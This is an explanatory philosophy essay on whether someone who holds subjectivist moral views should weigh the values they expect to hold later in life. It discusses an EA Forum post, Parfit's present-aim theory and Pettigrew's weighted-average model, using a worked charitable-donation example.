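# Whether to Give Weight to the Moral Values One May Hold in Future

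## What does the argument about future moral values say?

People's moral values change over their lives. Someone who thinks at twenty that eating meat is harmless may think at forty that it is a serious wrong, or the reverse. Most adults can name a moral view they have dropped, so they can expect to drop some of their present views too. Whether that expectation should affect what they decide today is a question in ethics, and an awkward one for people who think morality is subjective. If what is right for a person depends on that person's attitudes, and those attitudes are going to change, it is unclear whether only today's attitudes count or the later ones do too.

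Suppose a forty-year-old donor gives away £10,000 a year. She cares about farm animals far more than most people do, so she gives £9,000 to groups that campaign for better treatment of hens and pigs, and £1,000 to a malaria charity. She has watched older friends lose interest in the animal cause, and she expects to care about it a good deal less herself at sixty. Should that expectation change how she gives today?

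*Why I Don't Account for Moral Uncertainty* briefly argues that a person need not give weight to the moral values they may hold in future. It was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out, with evidence and reasoning, how to do the most good. The EA Forum's index of posts on the topic, *Moral uncertainty*, dates it to 11 January 2015 and does not name the author, who has since deleted the account. The author explained in the comments that they had only wanted to prompt discussion, and the part about future values is little more than half a dozen sentences long.

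### Bribery and the taste of apples

The author begins with a position they reject. On this view, a reasonable person spreads their confidence over several ethical theories, because intelligent people disagree about what is right and it would be foolish for any one of them to be certain that all the others are mistaken. This is called moral uncertainty, which means being unsure which moral view is correct and taking that into account when acting. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, is a book about the idea, with a chapter on the rule of maximising "expected choiceworthiness". A person following that rule multiplies how much each theory favours an act by their confidence in the theory, adds up the results and picks the act with the highest total. Someone who is 80% sure that the suffering of hens does not matter might still give up eggs under this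 rule, because going without eggs is a small loss if they are right and eating them is very bad if they are wrong.

Some philosophers reject this way of deciding without denying that there are moral facts. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that being uncertain about morality does not change what a person should do. The objection in the forum post is instead that there are no moral facts to be right or wrong about.

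Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. If realism holds and two people disagree about whether bribery is wrong, at least one of them is mistaken, just as in a disagreement about the height of a mountain. The author thinks instead that neither person is correct or incorrect. Their moral preferences differ, just as one person may find apples tasty and another disgusting. This is a form of subjectivism, the view that what is right for a person depends on that person's own attitudes.

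A subjectivist, who treats moral values like a taste for apples, seems to have nothing to be uncertain about. A realist who learns that many thoughtful people reject their view has some evidence of having missed something, but a person who likes apples and meets someone who hates them learns about the other person's taste and has no reason to doubt their own. Uncertainty requires a question that one might answer wrongly, and anyone can apparently answer "what do I value?" by consulting their own mind.

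(Strictly, the remark that neither party is correct would suit more than one theory. *Value uncertainty*, an essay that sorts these positions, also lists non-cognitivism, on which moral sentences express feelings and are neither true nor false, and error theory, on which they are attempts to state facts and always fail because no moral facts exist. But "subjective" is the post's own word, and the argument about future values is easiest to follow in those terms. Nor does giving up realism mean giving up on morality. Lukas Gloor, in *Moral uncertainty and moral realism are in tension* (2022), insists that anti-realism is a different view from nihilism or relativism, and the forum author plainly still has moral values and means to act on them.)

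Several kinds of doubt remain, though. The donor can be unsure of the facts, such as whether hens are conscious, which one commenter offered as an example of a factual question that passes for a moral one. She can misread her own attitudes, and *Value uncertainty* treats doubt about one's present values as a separate problem, since the same behaviour can fit several sets of values. She can also doubt subjectivism itself. The author considers the chance that realism is true, using a wager that Brian Tomasik sets out and rejects in *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*, but finds no reason there to change course. All of these doubts could arise for someone whose values were never going to change, whereas the proposal the author takes most seriously is about changes in values.

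### Donnelly's proposal

The author calls the proposal anti-realist moral uncertainty and credits it to Ruairí Donnelly, who "as far as I know" was the first to formalise it. The post gives no reference for it, and no text by Donnelly setting it out has been found, so this account relies on the author's paraphrase. The argument is that I do not know for certain what my future self will value. I may be a utilitarian today (someone who judges acts by their effect on everyone's wellbeing) and not be one tomorrow, so I choose to give some weight now to the values I may hold in future.

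This gives a subjectivist something to be uncertain about without assuming that moral facts exist. The donor's values at sixty are a fact about her psychology, and she can be wrong about what they will be. Tomasik raises the same idea in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), which he first wrote a year before the forum post and revised until 2017. He points out that a person might come to share the values of people they now disagree with, through new arguments, information, experience or social influence. He sees this as an extra reason to help such people when doing so requires little sacrifice, though he thinks the case for helping them is strong enough without it.

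Here is one way in which the donor might apply the proposal, with invented numbers. Suppose she thinks there are four chances in five that at sixty she will want only £4,000 of her £10,000 to go to farm animals, and one chance in five that she will still want £9,000 to go there. Her expected future preference is then

0.8 × £4,000 + 0.2 × £9,000 = £5,000.

If *w* is the weight she gives to her future values, the sum she gives to farm animals this year is

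(1 − *w*) × £9,000 + *w* × £5,000.

If she puts no weight on the values she may hold in future, she gives £9,000, as she does now. A weight of one quarter lowers this to £8,000, and a weight of one half to £7,000.

The paraphrase is less definite than this. It does not specify how much weight to give the future self's values or which date's values count, and the donor at fifty may disagree with the donor at seventy. It also leaves open how to combine the two sets of values. Two sums in pounds are easy to average, but many moral choices cannot be divided in this way. For those, she would have to compare how much something matters under her present values with how much it matters under her later ones. The literature on moral uncertainty contains a similar difficulty. According to the EA Forum index, there seems to be no principled way to compare what is at stake under different moral theories.

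### The three claims

The author thinks that the proposal makes sense and declines it all the same. The reasons take up three sentences, which come to this when set out as an argument:

1. A person who thinks that morality is subjective may ignore the moral values they will hold in future when they decide what to do now.
2. If they did count those values, this would probably bring them nearer to average human morality.
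3. Therefore, whether to count them is only a matter of personal preference.

The opening premise is that a person may choose not to account for their future self's values. The forum author describes making this choice and nowhere suggests that other people ought to make it too. The present-values view is stronger, holding that a person *should* decide by the values they hold now and give future values no weight of their own. On this view, the donor would be making a mistake if she cut her gift to £8,000 merely because of what she will value at sixty. The forum author thinks only that she makes no mistake by leaving it at £9,000.

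The premise about average human morality is a prediction, and the author puts it cautiously ("I might expect"). The post doesn't define average human morality, which here means the typical or mean moral outlook of people alive now, and it gives no evidence that people's values move towards it. In the donor's case, most people would give farm animals little or nothing, so any cut in her £9,000 brings her closer to them. The prediction has two parts. The first is that her own values will move towards the average as she gets older. The second is that counting her later values will move today's decision in the same direction. The second part follows arithmetically, at least under the averaging rule, because any weight between zero and one produces a sum between £9,000 and £5,000. The prediction therefore depends on how people's values change over time. It also matters mostly to people with unusual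 values, because someone who already thinks as most people do has little room to move towards the average.

It is harder to see how the conclusion follows, because the author moves from the prediction to the preference with only the word "so". Perhaps the average has no special authority for a subjectivist. Some people would welcome a pull towards it and others would resent it, and if morality is like the taste of apples, there is nothing more to say about who is right. Or the remark about the average may only explain why this author, with these values, dislikes the proposal, in which case subjectivism alone supports the conclusion. The text fits both readings, and on either one, a second donor with the same values and expectations who did cut her gift to £8,000 would be doing nothing wrong either.

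### Why future values might count

Anyone who disputes the opening premise needs a reason to give weight to future values, and the paraphrase of Donnelly gives none. It goes straight from "my values may change" to "I choose to give some weight". At least three different reasons could justify that step.

A donor's future values may be evidence about what she should value now. Suppose she expects to care less about hens at sixty because by then she will have read more and thought longer. A realist would treat her later view as evidence about the moral truth, while a subjectivist would have to treat it as evidence about herself, such as what she would value if she were better informed. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik reasons this way about other people, treating their beliefs as some evidence of what an idealised version of oneself would believe. The strength of the evidence depends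 on what causes the change. *Value uncertainty* lists several causes that have nothing to do with learning: misinformation, the example of attractive or high-status people, new circumstances late in life, and shifts in hormone levels. If the donor expects to stop caring about hens because her new friends will find the subject tiresome, that is very little evidence about how much she should care now.

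The donor at sixty may also be owed some consideration, much as another person would be, because she will have to live with what she decides at forty. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a Cardiff University blog post about decisions such as whether to become a parent, suggests that because present choices affect future selves, a person seems to have an obligation to take those selves' values into account, though they may be allowed to give their present values somewhat more weight. The post extends this obligation to past selves who made sacrifices for the present one. If this is right, the donor owes her older self consideration even if she will be no wiser at sixty and only fatigue and new friends will have changed her mind.

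Cooperation is another reason for the donor to consider her future values. Much of what she wants to achieve will take decades, and her later self will control the money. If she sets up a standing gift that she finds absurd at sixty, she can cancel it then, so a plan she can accept at both ages may help the hens more. The forum author ends by remarking that even someone who makes no allowance for moral uncertainty has good reasons to cooperate with people whose values differ from their own. Sebo (2014), in *Utilitarianism, Multiplicity, and Liberalism*, argues that utilitarians should tolerate disagreement within themselves for the same reasons that they should tolerate it between people. Such disagreement causes conflict, but it also lets a person experiment with ways of living, divide up labour and learn from themselves. The parallel with other people is imperfect when the selves live at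 different times. Tomasik's argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay relies heavily on repeated dealings, in which each side can answer good or bad treatment in kind. The donor at forty can never respond to what she does at sixty, when she can undo her earlier decisions.

These reasons can support different choices. If the donor puts her money into a trust that nobody can alter, she no longer needs her later self's cooperation, but that self may still have a claim, and her opinion may still be evidence. Or suppose an argument would change the donor's mind, but she will never hear it. Then no later self holds the changed view, so nobody with that view can have a claim or cancel a standing order, though what the donor would have thought might still be evidence. Even someone who holds the present-values view can accept a cooperative reason, because the donor would be accommodating her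 later self for the sake of the hens, whom she cares about now.

### Future values and idealised values

One commenter asked the author: if you do not account for the values of your future self, do you account for those of an idealised version of yourself who is more rational, cleverer and has thought about morality for longer? The author did not answer the question in the thread.

A person's future values are the moral values they will in fact hold later, whether or not those are an improvement. Their idealised values are the ones they would hold if they had full information and reflected carefully. *Value uncertainty* distinguishes the two and warns that it is hard to specify what idealising a person involves. It gives an example close to the donor's, in which Betty does not value the wellbeing of octopuses but would if she learned more about their nervous systems and behaviour. If she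 never does learn more, her future values will not include the wellbeing of octopuses, even though her idealised values do.

The donor may be in the same position. She expects her concern for farm animals to fall by the time she is sixty. She may also believe that if she spent those twenty years studying how hens and pigs live and thinking hard about it, her concern would grow. In that case, she has a reason to give the animals less than £9,000 this year if she gives weight to her future values, and more if she gives weight to her idealised values. Under subjectivism, as the forum author uses the term, what is right for her depends on her own attitudes. Her present, future and idealised attitudes all have some claim to count as her own, so subjectivism does not settle whether she should consult her future values, her idealised values or neither.

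## Why decide by present values alone?

The donor has to rank her options today, and she can rank them only by the values she has at forty. If she gives weight to her older self's values, she does so because of something she cares about now. People who hold the present-values view think this settles the matter. They think she should treat the likely change in her values like a forecast of illness or of a fall in the pound, as a fact about the future that may well affect her plans but that she judges by what she values now.

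### One more fact about the world

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, works in much this way. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, a short philosophical book of 2023, go through the steps with the example of someone deciding whether to have a child. The person asks whether their relationship will last and whether their finances will be stable, which gives four possible states of the world and, with two options, eight outcomes. They give each outcome a utility, a number for how much they want it. Then they compare the options by the same kind of sum as in the rule about expected choiceworthiness, with states of the world in place of moral theories:

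expected utility of an option = sum of (probability of each state × present utility of the outcome in that state).

Traditional decision theory does not need to distinguish present from future preferences, because it assumes that preferences stay the same. Strohmaier and Messerli think that people's most basic preferences do sometimes change, and not only because people learn new facts. They treat whether present or future preferences should then guide a choice as an open question, so the theory does not prove the present-values view by itself. But the point of calculating expected utility is to help a person choose by their own standards at the moment of choice, so it is natural to read the utilities as the ones they have then.

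On this reading, a forecast of changed values can push the donor in the opposite direction from Donnelly's proposal. Suppose she gives £10,000 a year for twenty years before she turns sixty and for twenty years after. She wants nine-tenths of her lifetime giving to go to farm animals, but she expects to send them only half of each year's money after sixty. She should therefore send them the whole £10,000 every year until she is sixty, and even that would bring their share of the lifetime total to only three-quarters.

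(She may not know what it will feel like to have stopped caring. L. A. Paul, whose work Strohmaier and Messerli discuss at length, argues that this kind of ignorance defeats the usual sum when someone decides whether to become a parent, because nobody can imagine being a parent beforehand. The problem seems less serious for the donor. She gives money for the sake of the hens, and she can rank outcomes for hens without knowing how she will feel about them at sixty.)

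The usual illustration of the present-values view is a thought experiment about a pill. Suppose someone offers a peaceful man a pill that would make him want to kill people. He knows he would be delighted with his new life after taking it, but he refuses because he now cares about the people he would kill. Say he assigns a utility of 0 to refusing, −1,000 to the killings, and 0 to taking the pill but never acting on the new desire. If he thinks there is a 90% chance that he would act on it, taking the pill has an expected utility of 0.9 × −1,000 = −900. After taking the pill he would assign the killings a utility of +50, but on the present-values view that number is not part of the calculation.

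The case is less decisive than it looks. Under the averaging rule, if he gave his future values a weight of one quarter, the total would be

0.75 × −900 + 0.25 × 0.9 × 50 = −663.75,

and he would still refuse. The better reason for leaving the future desire out altogether is what happens when it gets stronger. If the pill made him value the killings at +4,000, the total would be +225, and he ought to take it. It is hard to believe that a man who hates violence should find the pill more attractive the more bloodthirsty it would make him. Someone who wanted to keep the weighting could put a ceiling on how much strong feelings count, though they would need a reason for the ceiling.

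The man can also avoid the change by refusing the drug, whereas the donor cannot avoid turning sixty. A closer parallel would be a man who learns at bedtime that someone put the drug in his dinner and that it will take effect by morning. On the present-values view, he should lock away the knives and call the police, giving no weight to what he will want when he wakes up. Most people would agree that he should take these precautions, but most also share his horror of killing, so their agreement may have little to do with the fact that he feels it *now*.

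### Parfit's present-aim theory

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) sets out a general theory of this kind, which he calls the present-aim theory. It is about what people have most reason to do, whether or not those reasons are moral, and he describes three versions of it.

On the Instrumental version, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil their present desires, including their intentions and projects. The Deliberative version instead uses the desires the person would have, at the time of acting, if they knew the relevant facts, were thinking clearly and were free from distorting influences. Parfit supports a Critical version, which adds that some desires are irrational in themselves and give no good reason to act. It leaves open whether reason also requires certain desires, such as concern for other people's needs.

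The Deliberative version therefore gives weight to something like the donor's idealised values and none to her future ones.

Parfit's opponent is the self-interest theorist, who thinks that each person has most reason to do what would be best for themselves over their whole life. On one account of what is best for people, this means that they should fulfil all their own desires, giving present and future ones equal weight. The self-interest theorist thinks a person may ignore other people's desires because they are someone else's. Parfit asks why a person may not also ignore desires that are not theirs *now*. If a reason can depend on who has a desire, perhaps it can also depend on when they have it.

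The forum author faces the same question. When other people disagree with him about bribery, he sees no reason to adjust, because their moral preferences are not his. The preferences he will have in twenty years are not his yet either. Parfit says only that a present-aim theorist could make this point, and notes that people who accept the Critical version might reject it. Still, a subjectivist who ignores strangers' values but counts those of their own later self needs to explain why they treat the two differently.

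### Ideals and tastes

Parfit argues that the self-interest theory must be wrong at least about desires that rest on a judgement about what is worth wanting. In an example he takes from Thomas Nagel, a young man values sex, spontaneity, risk and strong emotions, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. He may be so sure these later values are worthless that he gives them no weight. But if he treats all his values as preferences, under some principle such as "Live in the life-style of your choice", prudence requires him to keep open the option of a respectable life.

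A self-interest theorist has to advise a young man, as a matter of prudence, not to sign a petition that might seriously embarrass his conservative middle-aged self, unless the benefits to him are large enough. Parfit thinks this is indefensible, because the young man would be giving the same weight to values he believes justified and values he believes contemptible. Similarly, people can admit that they may one day reject a belief they now hold, but they cannot meanwhile treat it as no truer than its denial.

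This is a good argument against giving the donor's present and future values *equal* weight, but it is less clear that it rules out giving future values a weight of one quarter. Parfit writes that a rational agent must give "priority" to present ideals, which is compatible with giving later ones a little weight. He concludes that the present-aim theory is correct about reasons of this kind, and that theory gives future ideals no weight of their own, but his argument refutes only equal weighting.

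Another difficulty for the forum author is that Parfit assumes here that ideals are more than preferences and that some are better justified than others. The forum author gives up that assumption by comparing moral values to a taste for apples, and so seems to belong with the young men who treat all their values as preferences and plan for respectability.

Another of Parfit's distinctions may help. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. A person who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if they will still feel like swimming by then. Other desires have no such condition. Parfit imagines wanting Venice to survive, and wanting it to survive even if he later stops caring about the city. A taste for apples is normally conditional, and anyone planting an apple tree for their old age would wonder whether they will still like apples. The donor's concern for hens is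 more like the wish about Venice. She wants them out of their cages whether or not she will be pleased about it at sixty. So a subjectivist can agree that neither tastes nor moral values are correct and still have a reason to plan for them differently. (This depends on the person. If the donor's main ideal were to live by whatever convictions she has at the time, her future values would matter to her, but only because her present values told her to consult them.)

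Parfit does not go so far as to say that future tastes must count even though future ideals need not. He considers someone who in youth wanted above all to be a poet and who has lost the desire without coming to think poetry any less worthwhile. If people must be neutral between all the times of their lives, this person has a strong reason to write poems now, despite no longer wanting to. Most people would find that hard to believe. But if the old desire counts for nothing because it is no longer present, Parfit does not see why a desire that is not yet present should count in full. He says only that the self-interest theorist needs a new explanation for treating past and future desires differently, and may have trouble finding one.

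In practice, the present-values view allows people to give considerable weight to their future tastes. If the donor expects to love opera at sixty, she can save for tickets now, because she now wants her later years to be pleasant. A person without this wish would be very odd. Parfit describes a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on the Wednesday. Parfit calls this irrational, and a defender of the Critical version could perhaps say the same of someone who was indifferent to all their pain after sixty.

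Parfit also asks why people should assume that their ideals are more likely to be right now than at some other time. He feels the force of this sceptical worry, but also the absurdity of telling people not to value more what they value more. He points out that if the worry succeeds, it also applies to other people's ideals. People would have to give equal weight to the ideals of everyone who is as likely to be right as they are, and those of the donor at sixty would be only one set among a great many.

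### The Russian who binds himself

Parfit describes a man who acts on his present ideals against the ones he fears he will have. A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that, if he loses them, she should think of the man who asks as a corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

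On the present-values view, the young man is doing exactly what he should. He wants the peasants to have the land and sees that he may himself threaten the plan. But Parfit tells the story in a discussion of promises and personal identity, to ask whether the wife may still consider herself bound. Normally the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. Similarly, if a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. If the husband's judgement is sound, his wife can refuse him only if she thinks that the young man she married has in some sense ceased to exist. Parfit thinks she could plausibly believe this.

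Beck (1989) replies in *Parfit and the Russians* that the young man breaks one of Parfit's own rules. If only the self who received a promise can release someone from it, then by the same reasoning one self cannot commit another, and the young man is signing away an inheritance that will belong to his later self. Beck adds that twenty years would have changed the wife too, so she may no longer be the self who promised. Marriage vows end when a spouse dies, and if losing his ideals means the husband has died, she is his widow and has no say over the document. Adams (1989) also criticises the practical conclusions Parfit draws from his account of personal identity, in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*.

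If the middle-aged landowner is a different self, the young Russian has given away somebody else's land. If he is the same man, he can release his wife from her promise, just as the general can countermand his own order. Neither point shows that the young man was wrong to try. The present-values view is about what he should aim for, given his ideals, though his wife may owe him less help than he hopes for.

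### Should people guard their values?

People on internet forums about rationality and altruism debate a similar question under the name "value drift", which means change in a person's values over time, especially change they would not now approve of. Part of that debate is about whether humanity should mind if its descendants, or the AI systems they build, end up with different values, but the main arguments also apply to a single person.

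One camp compares losing one's values to dying. People who see no way to avoid death persuade themselves that it isn't bad, and people who expect their values to change may be doing the same. But being unable to prevent a change doesn't show that it isn't a loss. If the donor stops caring about hens, the years after sixty will go worse by her present values than they could have gone. A slow change may be easier to accept than a sudden one, but the outcome for the hens is the same.

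Critics answer that a change of values can be an improvement even by the standards of the people who change. Earlier generations disapproved of lending money at interest, but they might have dropped the objection if they had seen how useful loans are in a modern economy. Those who favour deciding by present values alone can reply that these people would have kept their deeper aim, such as general prosperity, and corrected a mistake about how to achieve it. That seems right for moneylending, but some of what people now approve of would probably have appalled their ancestors however much they learned. History seems to lead towards one's own values, but this is not reassuring, because somebody who had wandered at random would also find that the path led to where they were standing.

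Others see no point in guarding values at all. They think people care about altruism because of their circumstances, and that it is fine if the concern disappears when those circumstances change. On this view, resisting the change is just attachment to whatever one happens to value at the moment.

But every value has causes that could have turned out differently, including the values the donor will have at sixty, which may come from fatigue and new friends. If an accidental origin disqualifies a value, she has no values left to choose by at any age. The claim that people should not bother to preserve such values is also a claim about what people should do, so it assumes a value that the donor may not share. A defender of drift can reply that he is only describing how minds adapt to their surroundings, not telling anyone what to do. If so, he has given her no reason to cut her £9,000. She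 has been given no reason to fight the change either, and if she values openness to change more than the hens, she can let it happen.

### What the younger self could have done

Suppose that at twenty the donor was devout, had inherited £50,000, and wanted most of all to see old churches repaired. On the present-values view, she should have ignored the possibility that she would become an atheist and put the money into an irrevocable trust for church roofs. At forty she would wish it had gone to the hens. But if she is right at forty to disregard the values she may hold at sixty, then by the same reasoning she would have been right to set up the trust at twenty.

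Defenders of the view can agree. They think everyone should always decide by the values they have at the time, which is no more contradictory than thinking that both players in a chess game should try to win. The donor does not have to believe that churches matter more than hens. She can regret the trust, and break it if she finds a way, while admitting that she made no mistake in setting it up at twenty.

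But if she agrees, she can no longer complain that her younger self was wrong to disregard her, and many people in her position would want to make that complaint. She also has to take an odd attitude to her own projects. Parfit imagines paying for fifty years into a fund to preserve Venice, then ceasing to care about the city because his taste in architecture has changed. On the present-aim theory, his fifty years of caring give him no reason to make another payment.

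The donor must expect the same of herself. If she pays for a campaign against cages now and agrees with the farmers by the time she is sixty, she should then pay to undo her own work. Each gift would be right by the values she held when she made it, but the two might cancel out. She can try to avoid this by choosing projects she won't later want to undo.

How short the present is also matters. Parfit describes deciding to rip a plaster off his leg in one go and then, when the moment comes, preferring to ease it off hair by hair. The donor might resolve in spring to give £10,000 in December, then find in December that she would rather have a new kitchen. If only the desires of the moment count, she should buy the kitchen. The Deliberative version excludes wishes that depend on confusion or distortion, but Parfit thinks a preference for what is near can survive clear thinking.

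The present-values view may be hardest to accept when the drugged dinner case is reversed. Suppose a man who wants to kill people learns at bedtime that he will wake up gentle. The view implies that he should kill them before he falls asleep. A subjectivist can condemn him by her own values and try to stop him, but she cannot say that he is reasoning badly unless she adopts something like Parfit's Critical version and calls the desire itself irrational. Giving weight to future values would restrain this man a little, but it would also give the peaceful man in the original case some reason to leave a knife out. Anyone who thinks that the violent man should wait and the peaceful man should lock the knife drawer is judging them by what they value, not by when they value it.

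## Do one's future selves have a claim to be counted?

A toothache at sixty will hurt as much as one at forty, so someone who neglects their teeth at forty only because the pain is twenty years off seems to be making a mistake. Many philosophers accept a principle that explains why, called temporal neutrality: the time at which something happens is not in itself a reason to care more or less about it. If the principle covers values as well as pains, the donor who decides only by what she values at forty may be making the same mistake.

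Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that nobody should prefer a smaller good now to a greater good later, unless the later one is less certain. John Rawls agreed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a rational person cares impartially about all the parts of their life. Thomas Nagel tried to explain why in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He argued that if someone will be in Rome in six weeks and will have a reason to speak Italian then, they have a reason to start learning it now. He thought that anyone who could not see this was failing to think of the present as one time among others in a single life.

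But Nagel does not extend this to every value a person may later hold. The young man in Parfit's petition example comes from Nagel's book, and Nagel too allows him to disregard his later values if he is convinced they are worthless. So even a leading defender of neutrality would allow the donor to ignore her older self's opinion of hens, at least if she thinks that opinion is mistaken and not merely different from her own.

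Meghan Sullivan defends a thorough version of neutrality in her book *Time Biases*. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about it, she expects people to care as much about their distant future selves as about their present ones, and she prefers to think of a person as one agent throughout life. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew instead treats a person as a series of selves who may disagree, and he has made the fullest case for giving the later ones a say.

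### Three answers Pettigrew rejects

When Pettigrew wrote *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he had spent more than ten years trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He did not much want to be a parent, but he had watched friends become parents and come to value parenthood above almost everything else. He asks which values someone in this position should use to decide. He first considers three existing answers.

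One answer is that people's values never really change. If Pettigrew likes lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays, and a friend offers on Monday to bring him a tub on Friday, he should ask for chocolate. He wants to enjoy his food all week, and only what he enjoys changes. Pettigrew accepts this answer for ice cream, but it is harder to apply to his example of Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a job in conservation, and who would come to value conformity more if she joined the police. The most natural value she might hold throughout is getting whatever she approves of at the time. But then she ought to change her values whenever the new ones would be easier to satisfy, however much she cares about the old ones. This answer also gives too little importance to long projects. Pettigrew imagines a woman who badly wants to have written a novel, and who knows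 that the wish will fade once she finishes it. She would never have what she wants at the time she wants it, yet it would hardly be irrational of her to write the book. The same is true of donating to a campaign that will free hens only after the donor has stopped caring about them.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested something close to the second answer, which is to ask which values one would prefer to have. This works for a man who thinks he is too serious and would like to enjoy frivolity a little more. It helps the donor less, because at forty she wants to care about hens, but at sixty she may be content not to, so she still has to choose between the two points of view. Pettigrew also sees no reason to give preferences about one's preferences priority over the preferences themselves. Someone who watches reality television and wishes they preferred Handel could end the conflict by learning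 to prefer Handel or by no longer minding that they don't.

The remaining answer, which would solve the problem completely, is that a person's values are estimates of what is objectively valuable. The donor at forty and the donor at sixty would then have different opinions about the same question, and she should act on her current opinion, adjusted for anything she can learn from the later one. A subjectivist could not use this answer, and Pettigrew thinks it requires far too many facts about value. He accepts that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger, but there would also have to be a fact about whether self-direction is better than conformity, and by exactly how much.

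### A group that decides together

Pettigrew's own answer relies on an argument about fairness. Suppose someone has to choose on behalf of a group whose members want the same things but disagree about the facts. She can listen to everybody, revise her beliefs and act on the revised beliefs. This wrongs nobody, because they were all trying to find the truth and she has done her best to find it. Now suppose the members want different things. If she asks them all what they want and then acts only on what she wants herself, they can reasonably complain. Pettigrew thinks a person's past and future selves could make the same complaint.

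He therefore recommends using one's present beliefs about the facts and a weighted average of the values of one's past, present and future selves. For each possible outcome, a person averages the utilities these selves would give it, using weights that add up to one. They then calculate expected utility as usual, with these averages in place of their present utilities.

By Aneri's present values, police work scores 3 and conservation 5. If she joined the police, she would come to give police work 10, whereas her values would stay the same if she chose conservation. Ignoring her past selves, she should join the police if she gives her future self a weight of more than two-sevenths. Each career is judged only by the selves she would have if she chose it. In *Prudence for changing selves* (2006), Bykvist applies a similar idea to someone who will wish they were single if they marry and married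 if they don't. Bykvist concludes that how a person would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant to what is prudent for them.

The donor will turn sixty whatever she does, so her case is simpler. Suppose she has to give this year's £10,000 to a single charity. At forty she scores the animal charity 10 and a health charity 4. At sixty she would score them 4 and 8. If *w* is the weight on her future self and she leaves out her past selves, the totals are

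animal charity: (1 − *w*) × 10 + *w* × 4 = 10 − 6*w*

health charity: (1 − *w*) × 4 + *w* × 8 = 4 + 4*w*.

They are equal when 10 − 6*w* = 4 + 4*w*, which gives *w* = 0.6. Below that she should give to the animals, and above it to the health charity. When she averaged two sums of money, any weight on her future values moved some money away from farm animals. Here a weight of one quarter changes nothing, but a weight of 0.61 moves the whole £10,000 to the health charity.

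Someone who holds the present-values view will say that none of this is needed, since any wish the donor has to consider her older self's opinion is already one of her present values. Pettigrew replies that the strength of a desire is a real feature of a person's mind, which shows in how disappointed they would be to lose something and what they would risk to get it. How strongly the donor feels about hens at forty is therefore a separate question from which values she should use to make a decision. The distinction is reasonable, but it does not show that she ought to give her later self any weight, which depends on the argument about fairness.

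### Are the two sets of scores on the same scale?

The figure of 0.6 assumes that a point is worth the same at forty as at sixty. If it isn't, averaging the donor's scores from the two ages is a mistake, like averaging Celsius and Fahrenheit readings. Her choice depends on the gap between the two charities at each age. At forty she prefers the animal charity by 6 points, and at sixty she would prefer the health charity by 4, so the choice flips when her later values get a weight of 6 ÷ (6 + 4), or 0.6. If each later point were worth two of her present ones, the later gap would be 8 and the choice would flip at about 0.43. If each were worth half a present point, it would flip at 0.75.

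Pettigrew considers several ways of putting different selves on one scale. The donor could imagine herself in her older self's position and ask which of them would mind more, but people are often worst at this when the change is greatest. Or she could score the worst outcome she can think of as 0 and the best as 1 at every age. But then a man who imagined ever worse tortures would raise his score for every better outcome, including eating a lemon ice cream. Pettigrew instead proposes matching intervals, using a difference between two outcomes that matters equally to both selves as a common unit. If the donor expects to care exactly as much at sixty as she does now about whether her sister recovers from an illness, she could measure her feelings about the charities against that.

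Pettigrew thinks such comparisons are easier between selves than between people, since a later self remembers much of what it was like to be the earlier one. Strohmaier and Messerli are less confident, because people forget how experiences felt and misremember how much they valued them. They cite Arif Ahmed's review of the book, *Choosing for Changing Selves, Richard Pettigrew* (2021), on this point. But they add that all decision theories rely on memories of what things were like, so the problem is no worse for Pettigrew than for his rivals.

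Another difficulty is that a score can mix values with beliefs. Pettigrew adapts an example from Matthias Hild about two friends, Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. Neither knows whether it is about the president or is a political drama set in the city. Maura would give the first 3 and the second −5, and Noni the reverse. Each is 75% confident that it is the kind she likes, so each gives the outing an expected score of

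0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × −5 = 1,

which beats staying at home at 0. But if they average their scores for each kind of film, both kinds come out at −1 and they should stay at home. The answer depends on how finely they describe the possibilities. Pettigrew admits that his own theory has this problem, though he thinks it can be dealt with.

The donor therefore needs to know why her older self would score the animal charity so low. If she would give it a 4 only because she had come to believe that its campaigns fail, the score reflects a factual belief, and she should use her present factual beliefs instead. Only the part of the score that doesn't come from such beliefs belongs in the average.

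### How much weight should each self have?

Pettigrew thinks rationality requires very little here beyond taking a weighted average. He offers considerations that might reasonably lead a person to choose one set of weights over another. Most of them come from Parfit's idea that what matters between a person's present and later selves is how closely they are connected psychologically, by memories, beliefs, intentions and so on. The weaker the connection, the less weight the later self should have.

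Suppose, with invented numbers, that the donor counts herself as five selves, at forty, fifty, sixty, seventy and eighty. On the scores above, the first two favour the animal charity and the last three favour the health charity. If all five count equally, the later view has a weight *w* of exactly 0.6, and the two charities tie. Now suppose that the connection weakens by a fifth every ten years, so the selves count for 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41. The last three then have 1.56 of the total 3.36, so *w* is about 0.46, and the animal charity wins by 7.2 to 5.9.

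Pettigrew thinks shared values are also a kind of connection, so a self who disagrees with the donor should count for less. If she halves the weight of the last three selves for this reason, *w* falls to about 0.30. Pettigrew is worried about alienation. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a student who would hardly recognise his decision as his own. He doesn't care about money, and even despises people who do, but he takes a business degree instead of an art degree because he expects to care about money later.

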